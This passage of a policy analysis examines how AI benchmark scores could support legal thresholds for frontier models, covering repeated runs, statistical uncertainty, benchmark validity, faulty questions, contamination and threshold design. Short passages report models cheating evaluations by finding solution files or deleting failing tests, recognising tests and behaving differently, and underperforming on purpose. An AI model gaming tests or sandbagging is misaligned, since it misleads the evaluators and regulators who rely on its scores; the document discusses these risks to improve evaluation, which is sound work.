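All these scores are correct, so a report that gives only "83%" is of little use. A standard has to specify the number of attempts and how to count them. The right choice depends on the danger. Someone attacking a computer network can often see at once whether an attempt worked and try again, so pass@5 is relevant. A novice in a chemistry laboratory may have no safe way to tell a good answer from a bad one, so the average is more relevant. For someone who wants the model to do a job unsupervised, the relevant score is the share of tasks it completes on every attempt.

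Researchers at Princeton University want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of attempts mostly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents, meaning systems that use tools to carry out tasks, and ran each task five times. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only marginally. Agents that handled technical failures well could still fail when someone reworded a request.

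These findings are preliminary and come from a limited set of benchmarks. But repeated runs are worth the money when a single success or failure could decide whether a law covers a model.

### Running the test and looking for faults

The International Network advises evaluators to try a few questions before running the full test, to check that the model understands the task and the software records its answers. Anyone repeating the test later needs the exact version of the model, the version of the evaluation code, all the settings and the complete logs.

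Evaluators also need to record which company ran the model. The same open-weight model may perform differently on different cloud services, for example because one company stores the parameters with less precision to save money, or accepts only shorter texts. Evaluators who run a model on their own servers can introduce such differences by mistake. They can compare a few results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large difference.

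The decision whether to allow internet access is particularly important, according to CAISI, because a model might look up the answers. Even without access, a model may find a solution file left in the test environment or delete a test that its program is failing. Evaluators can use other AI models and human reviewers to search the logs for such cheating, as METR does.

Reading the raw results can also reveal mistakes by the evaluator. NFHA used automatic scoring for its housing test, but its staff found invented facts and faulty instructions that the scoring had missed. The Princeton researchers found errors in the answer key of τ-bench, a test of customer service. Two laboratories that use the same faulty answer key can get the same score and both be wrong.

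### Accuracy on these questions and on all questions of this kind

Chance still affects the score after the settings are fixed. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of AI 800-3, separates two meanings of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the specific questions in the test, while generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. A regulator worried about software flaws mostly cares about the wider population of flaws, not the 200 in a particular benchmark.

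Suppose a model makes five attempts at each of 200 questions and gets 70% of the 1,000 answers right. Its benchmark accuracy and its generalised accuracy are both estimated at 70%, but their uncertainty differs. The standard errors, which measure how far the estimates typically miss, are:

for these questions: √(W / nK)

for all questions of this kind: √((B + W/K) / n)

Here n is the number of questions and K is the number of attempts at each. B, the variance between questions, measures how much the model's chance of success differs from one question to another. W, the average variance within a question, measures how much the result changes between attempts at the same question. For answers that are either right or wrong, B and W add up to the accuracy multiplied by the error rate, which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in this example. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction.

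| How the model behaves | B | W | Interval for these 200 questions | Interval for all questions of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a 70% chance on every question | 0 | 0.21 | ±2.8 points | ±2.8 points |
| Finds some questions harder, and varies between attempts | 0.08 | 0.13 | ±2.2 points | ±4.5 points |
| Always repeats its answer | 0.21 | 0 | No sampling error | ±6.4 points |

A common mistake is to treat all 1,000 answers as independent, which gives ±2.8 points whether or not the model repeats its answers. This margin is right for the wider population of questions only if the model has the same chance of answering every question correctly. If the model always repeats its answer, the four extra attempts at each question add no information, so the evaluator has only 200 independent results and the interval should be more than twice as wide.

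On the fixed questions, a model that always repeats its answers has no sampling error, because another run with the same settings would score 70% again. A different harness could still change the score.

In the middle row, raising the number of attempts from five to 50 would narrow the interval for the wider population only from ±4.5 to ±4.0 points. Using ten times as many questions, with five attempts at each, would narrow it to ±1.4 points. Both options would require 10,000 answers from the model, but the second would also require writing 1,800 new questions. Extra attempts are cheaper and help measure reliability, but they narrow the interval much less than extra questions do.

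NIST points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalised accuracy. An evaluator could then be confident that one model did better on this test, but not that it would do better on another test of the same kind. The formula for generalised accuracy also treats the benchmark questions as a random sample from a wider population of questions. Test designers usually choose questions that are interesting or easy to grade, so even the wider interval probably understates the uncertainty.

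### What mixed models add

AI 800-3 also demonstrates a more detailed kind of analysis, the generalised linear mixed model. In this name "model" means a set of statistical assumptions. A simple version, for several AI models that answer the same questions, is:

ln(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)) = θ_i − d_j

d_j ~ Normal(0, σ²)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p_ij | The chance that AI model i answers question j correctly in one attempt |
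| ln(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)) | The log-odds of a correct answer |
| θ_i | The ability of AI model i |
| d_j | The difficulty of question j |
| Normal(0, σ²) | A bell curve of difficulties, with average 0 and standard deviation σ |

A generalised linear mixed model is "linear" because ability adds to the log-odds of a correct answer and difficulty subtracts from them. It is "generalised" because it can handle right-or-wrong answers as well as measurements such as height. It is "mixed" because it treats each AI model's ability as a fixed unknown and the question difficulties as random draws from a population. Assuming that this population follows a bell curve lets an evaluator estimate how an AI model would do on questions that aren't in the test. CAISI's combined scores for Chinese and American models also depend on ability minus difficulty.

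If a model has an ability of 1.4 and the questions' difficulties have a standard deviation of 2, the formula gives a success rate of 80% on a question of average difficulty, 97% on one that is one standard deviation easier, and 35% on one that is one standard deviation harder. The generalised accuracy is the average success rate over the whole bell curve of difficulties, about 70%, so this could be the model in the middle row of the earlier table. The benchmark accuracy is the average over only the questions in the test.

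NIST applied this kind of analysis to 22 AI models on three benchmarks. If its assumptions are right, the analysis gives about the same scores as simpler methods but narrower intervals for generalised accuracy. Its estimates of question difficulty can also help evaluators find bad questions. On GPQA Diamond, the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and models, or that the labels may be wrong.

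The analysis can also separate how much models' success varies between questions from how much it varies across repeated attempts at the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. On the table problems, their success varied more from question to question, but their answers to any one question were more consistent. A failed attempt was therefore more likely to be bad luck on the logic problems, which the average scores alone don't show.

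The bell curve may be a poor assumption, for example if half the questions are trivial and the other half nearly impossible. Evaluators can check for this, and NIST counts the ability to check assumptions as an advantage of the method. The simple version also assumes that the same questions are hard for every AI model, though evaluators can add a term for exceptions. Someone with one model and a few dozen answers has little data to test these assumptions.

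*Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, a talk on statistics, says that one such method, the generalised linear model, is 51 years old and argues that it solves nearly all versions of this problem. Britain's AI Security Institute has developed a related tool, HiBayES, that can also group questions into fields and subfields. If a cyber benchmark has 100 questions on websites and only 20 on industrial equipment, for example, the evaluator can estimate the uncertainty for each field and for the whole test together.

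If the test has many questions, the simpler formulas are probably enough for a regulator's official score. Mixed models are more useful for finding faulty questions and learning why two AI models with similar scores behave differently.

### Reporting the result

In its draft, NIST asks evaluators to publish the uncertainty with the score and to claim no more than the test covered. In the example of 200 questions on software flaws, an evaluator could honestly claim that a particular version of the model, with a certain harness, ten million tokens per attempt and no internet access, succeeded in 70% of its attempts. If the middle row of the table applies, the model would probably succeed in between 65% and 75% of attempts at similar questions. The result wouldn't support a claim that the model can find 70% of all software flaws.

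The draft also encourages evaluators to consider publishing results for individual questions, and it describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers argue that transcripts are essential for judging safety. On τ-bench, they found that agents most often broke the rules by making wrong charges and refunds, which the final scores alone would not have revealed. But publishing transcripts of a secret test would give away its questions. A regulator could instead let a second laboratory examine the transcripts confidentially and rerun part of the test.

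Two evaluators who follow all nine practices could still get different scores, because the draft mostly lets them choose the settings. This suits a voluntary guide for many kinds of organisations, but The Box Commons objects that the draft doesn't address tests used for certification. A legal test would have a similar problem, and somebody would have to choose a single harness, budget, number of attempts and way of counting those attempts.

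A single body could also run the official test on every model. NIST is developing a programme, AI Technology Evaluation, that it wants to automate fully and use to test leading commercial, academic and open-source models across hundreds of tasks, data sets and fields. Anyone who accepts the rules can take part. If one body ran the same test on every model with the same software, far fewer differences between scores would come from evaluators' choices, but a badly chosen setting would affect every result.

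## Checking that the measure captures what it claims

Laboratories that use the same questions, harness and token budget should get nearly the same score, but they can all be wrong about what it means. For example, a test meant to measure programming skill can give a model 70% every time while mostly rewarding memory.

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts an outcome outside the test. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, also lists content validity, which is whether a test covers the whole ability or only the part that is easy to measure.

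A written driving test may measure knowledge of traffic rules very well and still poorly predict who will have an accident. Legislators mostly want the prediction, since they care about a model's score on a cyber test only if it is related to what people could do with the model.

NIST has tested narrower technologies for decades. In translation, speech recognition and face recognition, it had something outside the measure to check it against.

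### Translation and human judgement

Developers of translation software wanted a program to grade translations, because human judgements are slow, expensive and hard to standardise. Such a program, called a metric, usually compares the software's output with one or more human translations, known as references. BLEU, the best-known metric, counts how many short word sequences in the output also appear in the references.

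NIST ran two challenges, in 2008 and 2010, that tested metrics for scoring translation software. *MetricsMaTr10 Evaluation Overview & Summary of Results* (Peterson, Przybocki and colleagues, 2010) reports that 13 participants submitted 32 metrics to the first challenge. NIST added seven older metrics for comparison. People used a seven-point scale to rate how well each translation kept the original meaning, and the metrics scored the same translations.

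NIST then calculated Spearman's correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 if both put the translations in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The table shows the best results from NIST's *Metrics for Machine Translation Evaluation* for translation into English with one reference translation.

| What the metric had to rank | Best older metric | Best new metric in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
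| Short segments of text | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Whole documents | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Translation systems | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The metrics were much better at ranking systems than at grading short segments, because errors on individual segments partly cancel out over a large test. The figures slightly overstate the metrics' performance, since each comes from the metric that did best. But *Correlating Automated and Human Assessments of Machine Translation Quality* (Coughlin, 2003) had compared BLEU and a NIST metric with 124 human evaluations and also found close agreement when the samples were large enough.

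Even so, NIST acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that automatic metrics can be used to predict with confidence how useful and reliable translation software is in real use. The metrics' scores agree with those of human graders, but a translated repair manual could be graded well and still contain a mistake that leads a mechanic to fit a part backwards.

### Speech and reference transcripts

For speech recognition, NIST compared the software's output with a transcript of what the speaker had said. The measure is the word error rate:

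word error rate = (inserted words + deleted words + substituted words) / words in the transcript

Suppose a newsreader says "the minister did not sign the new treaty" and the software writes "the minister did sign a new treaty". The software has deleted one word and substituted another, so the error rate is two errors in eight words, or 25%. The formula counts both errors equally, although losing "not" reverses the meaning and writing "a" for "the" hardly matters.

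In NIST's 1998 test of speech recognition on English broadcast news, the best system had an error rate of 13.5%, compared with 16.2% a year earlier (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results*, 1998). A low error rate on newsreaders' speech doesn't guarantee a low one on phone calls, and by 2002 NIST had separate tasks for the two.

A transcript used to score speech recognition software has to be more accurate than the software. NIST's *ASR Metrics* describes a collection of broadcasts whose human-made closed captions had a word error rate of 10.3%. If NIST had used these captions as the answer key, perfect software would have appeared to get about one word in ten wrong. NIST instead scored systems against more careful transcripts of two ten-hour samples.

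### Faces and known identities

Of the abilities NIST has tested, face recognition had the clearest correct answers, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, tested 127 algorithms, mainly on 26.6 million police portraits of 12.3 million people. Developers sent NIST prototypes of their software, and NIST ran them on photographs that the developers couldn't see.

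NIST measured two error rates. The miss rate is the share of searches for someone who is in the database that fail to return that person. The false positive rate is the share of searches for someone who isn't in the database that return another person.

The error rate depends heavily on how people use the software. With 12 million people in the database, one Microsoft algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.45% of searches. When NIST required a match strong enough to keep false positives to one search in a thousand, the same algorithm missed the right person in 15.8% of searches. A detective who will review a list of candidates anyway should use the first figure, while a licensing office that checks thousands of photographs a day and can't review them all by hand should use the second.

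NIST had kept its old photographs, so it could repeat its 2013 test exactly in 2018. The best algorithm's miss rate had fallen from 4.1% to 0.23%. Few AI benchmarks could support this kind of comparison, because most saturate within three years.

Grother and colleagues also inspected the errors. In about 15% of 600 misses, the records had wrongly given two different people the same identity. Another 30% or so included a photograph of a tattoo of a face. No algorithm could match these pairs, so even perfect software would have had a miss rate of about 0.18%, the same as the best algorithm on its easiest setting. About 46% of the false positives they inspected were correct matches, because the database contained the same person under two identities. They couldn't decide about another third.

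An accurate average can also hide large differences. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) found in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* that false positive rates often varied by a factor of ten to more than 100 between demographic groups. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) warned that its low error rates came mostly from excellent photographs taken with an attendant present, and that accuracy would fall in other conditions. NIST could find and measure these problems because it knew who was in each photograph, but that didn't make its results valid for every use.

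### What is missing for general AI

NIST could look up whose face was in a photograph, but no equivalent record shows whether a model is highly capable. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that AI benchmarks, unlike rulers or scales, measure abstract qualities for which no definite metric exists. The EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, without specifying what those models have to be good at.

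Researchers disagree about how to define narrower abilities too. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, meaning that there were many possible definitions or no clear one. Without an agreed definition, two researchers can agree on every score from a reasoning test and still disagree about whether it is a good test of reasoning.

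There is also no record of the harms that a law on frontier AI is mostly meant to prevent. Suppose 15 frontier models are in use, and each has a 1% chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe. On average, a catastrophe would happen about once every seven years, and by then developers would have replaced all the models several times. Safeguards make catastrophes even rarer. If a model scores high on a test of dangerous capabilities and its developer safeguards it well, the absence of an attack doesn't show that the score was wrong.

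Regulators could check scores against more common events, such as minor cyberattacks, but there are few frontier models to compare. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 14 to 16 models a year with training compute within a factor of ten of the largest run's. If a test score has a correlation of 0.6 with some outcome across 15 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.85, so the test could be almost useless or very good. With 53 models, the interval would be 0.39 to 0.75. The real uncertainty is greater, because several of the models usually come from the same developer and share data and methods.

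### How well designers check their benchmarks

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review benchmarks presented at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Benchmark designers often chose questions because they were easy to get. For example, questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on them doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers, although both involve arithmetic.

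The review covers academic benchmarks up to 2024, so it is weak evidence about newer tests by organisations such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. When two reviewers read the same paper, they also agreed only moderately. But the gaps are too large for a few disputed judgements to explain.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested benchmarks directly instead of reviewing the papers about them. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, discarded eight benchmarks with unsuitable results, and compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. Two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should rank models similarly, and should agree with each other more than either does with a benchmark of something else.

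Results from reasoning benchmarks agreed about as well with results from knowledge benchmarks as they did with one another. A regulator who used one of each would mostly get the same ranking twice. This fits Ho and colleagues' finding that one number predicts most scores fairly well, but it means a benchmark's label is a poor guide to how it differs from the others.

Safety benchmarks often disagreed even when they had the same label. Desai and colleagues say a quality like bias may have several unrelated parts, so they don't conclude that the benchmarks are badly made. The disagreement is still a problem for a proposal in one of the Joint Research Centre's studies to add safety benchmarks to the EU's trigger, because whether the law covered a model could depend on which benchmark the regulator chose.

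Desai and colleagues found that having the same answer format was about twice as strong a predictor of agreement between two benchmarks as having the same subject. They distinguished three formats: multiple-choice questions, free answers that a program compares with a key, and free answers that another AI model grades.

They also found that BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, is probably mislabeled. In one question, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't contain enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just be bad at reasoning. Accuracy scores on BBQ were more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. Developers often report no other bias benchmark when they release a model.

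All the tasks in this study required a single answer, so the results may not apply to long tasks such as attacking a simulated network. The general pattern was the same for models released before and after October 2024.

### Broken questions

NIST could estimate how many of its photographs had the wrong label. AI evaluators have found similar mistakes in tests that were already widely used.

SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, gives a model real problems from software projects and runs test programs on its solutions. OpenAI published an audit of it in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the company examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% had faulty test programs that rejected correct solutions.

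OpenAI had chosen the 138 problems most likely to be faulty, so the same percentage can't be applied to the rest. The audit still established faults in at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or about 16%. A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore score only 84%. CAISI measured 81% for GPT-5.5 on this benchmark in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 that spring. Differences between models near that level may have little to do with programming skill.

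A score well above 84% wouldn't necessarily be better evidence of skill, because a model could pass the faulty tests by remembering the original programmers' solutions. OpenAI found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

Epoch found problems in its own mathematics benchmark too. In June 2026 it released a corrected version of FrontierMath (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*), which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The rise in the best score on the hardest tier is therefore based on results from two somewhat different tests. The rise is too large for the corrections to explain most of it, but a legal threshold of, say, 60% would have meant something different on each version.

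Faulty questions distort the scores of the strongest models most. A weak model fails many questions whether or not the answer key is right, so a few faulty questions hardly affect its score. For a very strong model, they may account for most of its apparent mistakes. A frontier law is meant to identify these strong models, so a regulator should pay experts to check the questions that the best models fail and a sample of those they pass.

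### Contamination and training to the test

Test questions and answers can get into a model's training data by accident, because developers collect text from the web, where people publish benchmarks. The model can then reproduce an answer it couldn't have worked out.

Evaluators can look for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind. If a model gets 80% on the old questions and 62% on the new ones, it may have memorised some of the old ones, or the new ones may be harder. An older model whose training ended before either set was published can help distinguish the two explanations, because it can't have memorised any of the questions. If it does equally well on both sets, the newer model's drop is probably due to contamination.

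Contamination may affect absolute scores more than rankings. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) mentions an index of AI prices, adjusted for quality with benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks suspected of contamination left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but changed the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. A regulator who only wants to know which models are best may be able to tolerate some contamination. Contamination is a bigger problem for a law with a fixed passing score, because scores can rise without any gain in ability.

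Held-out test sets, whose questions developers never see, are the usual protection. NIST could keep its photographs secret because it ran the face recognition software on its own computers. A closed AI model usually runs on its developer's computers, so an evaluator has to send the questions to the developer, which could record them even if it has promised not to. A regulator would need either access to the model on a secure computer outside the developer's control or a new set of questions for each important test.

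Even when the questions are secret, developers can train their models for the test on similar tasks. This makes the model better, but the improvement may be limited to that kind of task. Developers of translation software similarly tuned their systems to score well on the metrics. NIST warned in its plan for the 2010 challenge that "these optimizations fail in the same respects that the metrics fail". If a metric ignored a certain kind of mistake, these developers had no reason to correct it.

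The effect may be modest on average. Ho and colleagues found that models had a small advantage, possibly due to chance, on the benchmarks that developers report. But a legal threshold would give developers a new reason to train for the test, or to avoid training for it if a low score kept them outside the law. Evidence from benchmarks without legal consequences can't show how large that effect would be. A regulator could check for it by testing the same ability in a second format and looking for models whose two results are unusually far apart.

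### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Test tasks often look artificial. They may have unusually neat instructions, an invented company with no history, or a scoring program in the same folder as the work. A model that detects these signs might be more careful than usual, refuse more requests, or perform below its ability.

A model that recognises a test may get a misleading score. Repeating the test or adding more questions of the same kind doesn't help, because the model may recognise the test every time. An evaluator can make the tasks look more like ordinary work, and compare the model's behaviour in the test with records of its ordinary use. Large differences are a warning sign, but their absence doesn't prove that the model didn't recognise the test.

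The consequences depend on what the test is for. In a test of dangerous abilities, the main concern is that the model scores below its real ability, so a regulator should treat the score as a minimum. In a test of whether a model behaves safely, the model may behave better than it does in ordinary use, and the score could make that use look safer than it is.

### Whether scores forecast anything

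Benchmark scores predict other benchmark scores fairly well. Zhu tested this with Artificial Analysis data on 96 model versions with results on 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks, including GDPval, were meant to represent paid work. Zhu hid the results for one of these four at a time and tried to predict them from other information about the models.

| Information used for the prediction | Variation in scores explained |
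|---|---|
| When developers released the models, and their scale | 46% |
| Average score on the other 11 benchmarks | 77% |
| Three underlying abilities, estimated from the other 11 | 81% |

An average of other benchmarks was therefore a much better predictor than release date and scale. This is close to the comparison a legislator needs, which would use training compute, but developers publish too little about theirs. Splitting the average into three abilities helped only a little, and made the predictions worse with some statistical methods. Prediction was also easier because the remaining 11 benchmarks always included the other three on paid work.

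All 12 results come from tests. Ho and colleagues' combined score also predicts time horizon well, but time horizon comes from tests too. These findings are evidence that the tests measure something in common, but a regulator also needs to know whether what they measure matters outside the tests.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied how AI affects software development. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that they found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

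If a group of programmers used to produce 100 units of code and ten releases a year, these figures would mean up to 280 units of code and 13 releases. A benchmark that predicted the amount of code might look excellent but would greatly overstate the effect on releases, and even more the effect on the number of people who want the software. The study measured the effects of using AI, not whether better benchmark scores lead to more releases, so it doesn't directly test any benchmark. Additional code may also take time to lead to new products. But the study illustrates how much a test's apparent value can depend on which outcome a researcher chooses.

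Similarly, in biology, models did well on questions about laboratory work, but the trial with novices found no clear benefit in the laboratory. In both cases, the model improved one part of the work, but the result also depended on parts it hadn't improved.

A regulator therefore has to choose an outcome before claiming that a score predicts anything. Catastrophes are too rare to use, and scores on similar question sets are too easy to predict. A reasonable compromise is a realistic exercise that takes much more time and money than the test itself, such as an attack on a simulated network for questions about software flaws, or an occasional trial with people for biology questions.

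### A validation plan

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a cyber index is good enough to use in a law. The index combines several sets of questions and short tasks, and takes a day to run. The outcome is the share of steps that a model completes in a long attack on a simulated company network. This attack test takes weeks to set up and is not part of the index.

The regulator first uses existing models to estimate how the index relates to the outcome. Then, for each new model, it writes down a prediction before running the simulated attack and gives a copy to someone independent. The written prediction also specifies the version of the index, the harness, the token budget and the result that would count as failure. Otherwise, it is easy to find a reason afterwards to dismiss a bad prediction.

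Zhu predicted that adjusting for release dates would reduce the share of common variation due to the strongest factor by at least 15 percentage points. The share fell by 14.9 points, and Zhu reported that the prediction had failed. It would have held under two other reasonable analyses, which Zhu also reported.

The regulator should hold back some tasks and some models for a final check. For example, it could build two simulated networks and use only one to develop the predictions. It should choose the held-back models by date, because a law applies to models that don't exist yet. A random split could also put two versions of the same model on opposite sides, and predicting one from the other would be too easy.

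The next step is to make a second set of predictions from training compute alone. Larger models tend to do better on most tests, so an index can appear to work even if it adds no information beyond the operation count. When Kearns (2026) adjusted benchmark scores for model size in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so some of their agreement had reflected size. If a developer doesn't disclose a model's compute, the regulator would have to ask for it confidentially or use a published estimate with its uncertainty.

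The table uses invented results for six new models.

| Model | Steps completed | Predicted from compute | Predicted from the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 55% | 45% |
| B | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| C | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| D | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| E | 35% | 50% | 30% |
| F | 60% | 65% | 75% |
| Average error | | 14 points | 8 points |

The index's average error is about six points smaller than compute's, but with only six models, the regulator can't rule out that compute predicts just as well. The index's advantage varies a lot from model to model, and compute predicted better for model F, so the 95% interval for the average advantage is wide, from about −4 to 15 points. If the same average and spread continued over 24 models, the interval would be about 2 to 10 points, and the regulator could be fairly confident that the index was better.

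The regulator should publish the results for every model, including F, and describe any changes to the plan. If it published only the five good predictions, the index would seem far more reliable than it is. The details of the simulated network can stay secret, since outsiders need only the predictions, the outcomes and a description of the task to check the calculation. An index that fails should have no role in the law until a revised version has passed on new models. Testing the revised version on the same six models would prove little, because its designers would already know the results.

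Each new generation of models needs the same check. A good record with older models is useful evidence, but the relationship can change when developers adopt a new training method, as the link between compute and capability did with reasoning models. The regulator would also have to replace the simulated network once models completed nearly all of it, and run some models on both versions to keep the results comparable.

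## Turning a score into a legal line

Even if a score forecasts real outcomes well, someone still has to choose the legal threshold, decide whether it should rise as models improve, and decide who may change it later.

### A worked proposal for Europe

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) made these choices for the EU's AI Act in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. They took the results of more than 30 models on four benchmarks of general knowledge, graduate-level science, mathematics and programming. They then calculated a weight for each benchmark from how the results rise and fall together. The table applies these weights to an invented model.

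| Benchmark | Weight | Model's result | Weight × result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 2.60 | 70% | 1.82 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 3.27 | 45% | 1.47 |
| MATH Level 5 (mathematics) | 2.30 | 55% | 1.27 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 1.98 | 80% | 1.58 |
| Total | | | 6.14 |

The model's score is this total minus 5.25, or 0.89. The legal line is the score of a reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o, which scores 0.99, as an example. They would leave the choice of reference model to the regulator, since it depends on law and policy as well as science.

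The model in the table is therefore just below the line. Four more percentage points on GPQA Diamond would raise its score to 1.02, just above it. Because the results are added together, a model can also make up for weak programming results with strong science results.

To save money, they would start with the cheapest tests. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further testing, and neither would one that then scored below 40% on GPQA Diamond and 45% on MATH. Only the rest would take the expensive tests of longer programming work. These percentages are also illustrative. This order could miss a model trained only to exploit software flaws, because it might score too low on the general knowledge test to reach the programming tests.

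Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks and the line every six months. Progress since then supports frequent updates. By spring 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored nearly twice as high as GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, although it was well behind the best American models. A line set at GPT-4o's level would therefore no longer distinguish frontier models from the rest.

### Raising the line or leaving it where danger begins

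Suppose the best model scores 160 on some index and the best score rises by 14 points a year. One law covers models within 10 points of the best, and another covers models that score at least 155.

| | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 160 | 174 | 188 |
| Moving line | 150 | 164 | 178 |
| Fixed line | 155 | 155 | 155 |

A model that scores 156 today is above both lines. In about five months, it will fall below the moving line. The fixed line will still cover it, but in two years that line will also cover new models more than 30 points behind the best.

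A moving line suits a regulator who wants to examine the few most advanced models and learn what is coming. If the concern is a specific danger, a fixed line works better, because the danger doesn't shrink when competitors release better models. *California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on frontier AI, acknowledges in its findings that models behind the frontier may pose a significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

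The point where danger begins can move too. Companies may fix the flaws that a model exploits, or defenders may get equally good AI. Heim and Koessler list such changes as reasons to raise a threshold, but more numerous or more determined attackers would be a reason to lower it. An official should therefore need evidence about the danger, not just the release of better models, to move this kind of line. A law could also use both kinds, with a moving line for reporting and a fixed one for safeguards.

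If the line moves automatically, leading developers have some control over it. Erben and colleagues raise this objection to thresholds tied to the largest known training run, and it applies to test scores too. In the example, a company with an unreleased model that scores 175 could announce the result, which would raise the line to 165 and free its own older models from the law. Or it could keep the result secret, which would leave its competitors covered. Using the trend across several frontier models would make the line harder to manipulate. Erben and colleagues also recommend that regulators publish the range they expect for future thresholds, so that developers can plan.

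### One test or several

A law that uses two tests has to specify whether a model must reach the line on one of them or on both. Suppose each test misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are unrelated. If reaching the line on either test is enough, the law misses 4% of dangerous models and covers 19% of harmless ones. If a model must reach it on both, the law misses 36% of dangerous models and covers 1% of harmless ones.

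In practice, errors on the two tests are often related, since a model that underperforms on purpose can do so on both, so the second test helps less than this arithmetic implies. The choice is easier when the tests measure separate dangers. A model that is dangerous in biology shouldn't be exempt because it is bad at cyberattacks, so reaching either line should be enough for the law to apply.

### How many runs it takes

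Suppose a law covers any model that succeeds in at least 50% of attempts at a simulated cyberattack, and a model succeeds in six attempts out of ten, as Claude Mythos Preview did in Britain. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 31% to 83%, so the result doesn't establish whether the law covers the model.

Running more attempts makes a score more precise, but only slowly. An evaluator needs roughly 200 attempts to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 60% from one of 50%, at the usual 5% significance level. Distinguishing 70% from 50% takes about 47 attempts, and distinguishing 55% from 50% takes nearly 800. In the British test, a model could process up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so 200 attempts could use 20 billion tokens and cost $100,000 at an assumed price of $5 per million. The result would still apply only to that one simulated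 network.

Most models won't be close to the line, so the evaluator could start with 20 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 10% has about a 99% chance of succeeding five times or fewer, and a result that low is enough to rule out a true rate of 50%. Only unclear cases would need the full 200 attempts. The evaluator has to fix this plan in advance, because someone who checks after every attempt and stops at a convenient moment will make more mistakes.

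The law also has to specify how to treat unclear results. It could cover a model unless the test shows that its success rate is below 50%, cover it if the model succeeds in at least half of the attempts, or cover it only if the test shows that the rate is above 50%. The table gives the chance that each rule covers a model, where "shows" means that the 95% interval excludes 50%.

| The law covers the model | True rate 40%, 10 attempts | True rate 60%, 10 attempts | True rate 40%, 200 attempts | True rate 60%, 200 attempts |
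|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unless the test shows it is below the line | 95% | Over 99% | 17% | Over 99% |
| If at least half of the attempts succeed | 37% | 83% | Under 1% | Over 99% |
| Only if the test shows it is above the line | Under 1% | 5% | Under 1% | 83% |

With ten attempts, the choice of rule matters more than the model's ability. The strictest standard of proof would miss 95% of models with a true rate of 60%. It would also give developers a reason to test as little as possible, whereas the first rule gives a developer with a harmless model a reason to pay for more attempts.

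### Which mistake is worse

The right rule depends on the cost of each mistake. Let F be the cost of imposing a duty on a harmless model, and M the harm that the duty would prevent if the model were dangerous. Covering the model is worthwhile if the chance that it is dangerous is higher than:

F / (F + M)

If a full round of testing and stronger security costs $10 million and would prevent $190 million of expected harm from a dangerous model, the law should cover any model with more than a 5% chance of being dangerous. If a long release delay costs $200 million and would prevent $300 million of harm, the law should require it only when that chance is above 40%. Nobody can estimate M accurately for a catastrophe, but the comparison still shows that cheap duties justify a low line and the first rule in the table, while expensive ones need better evidence.

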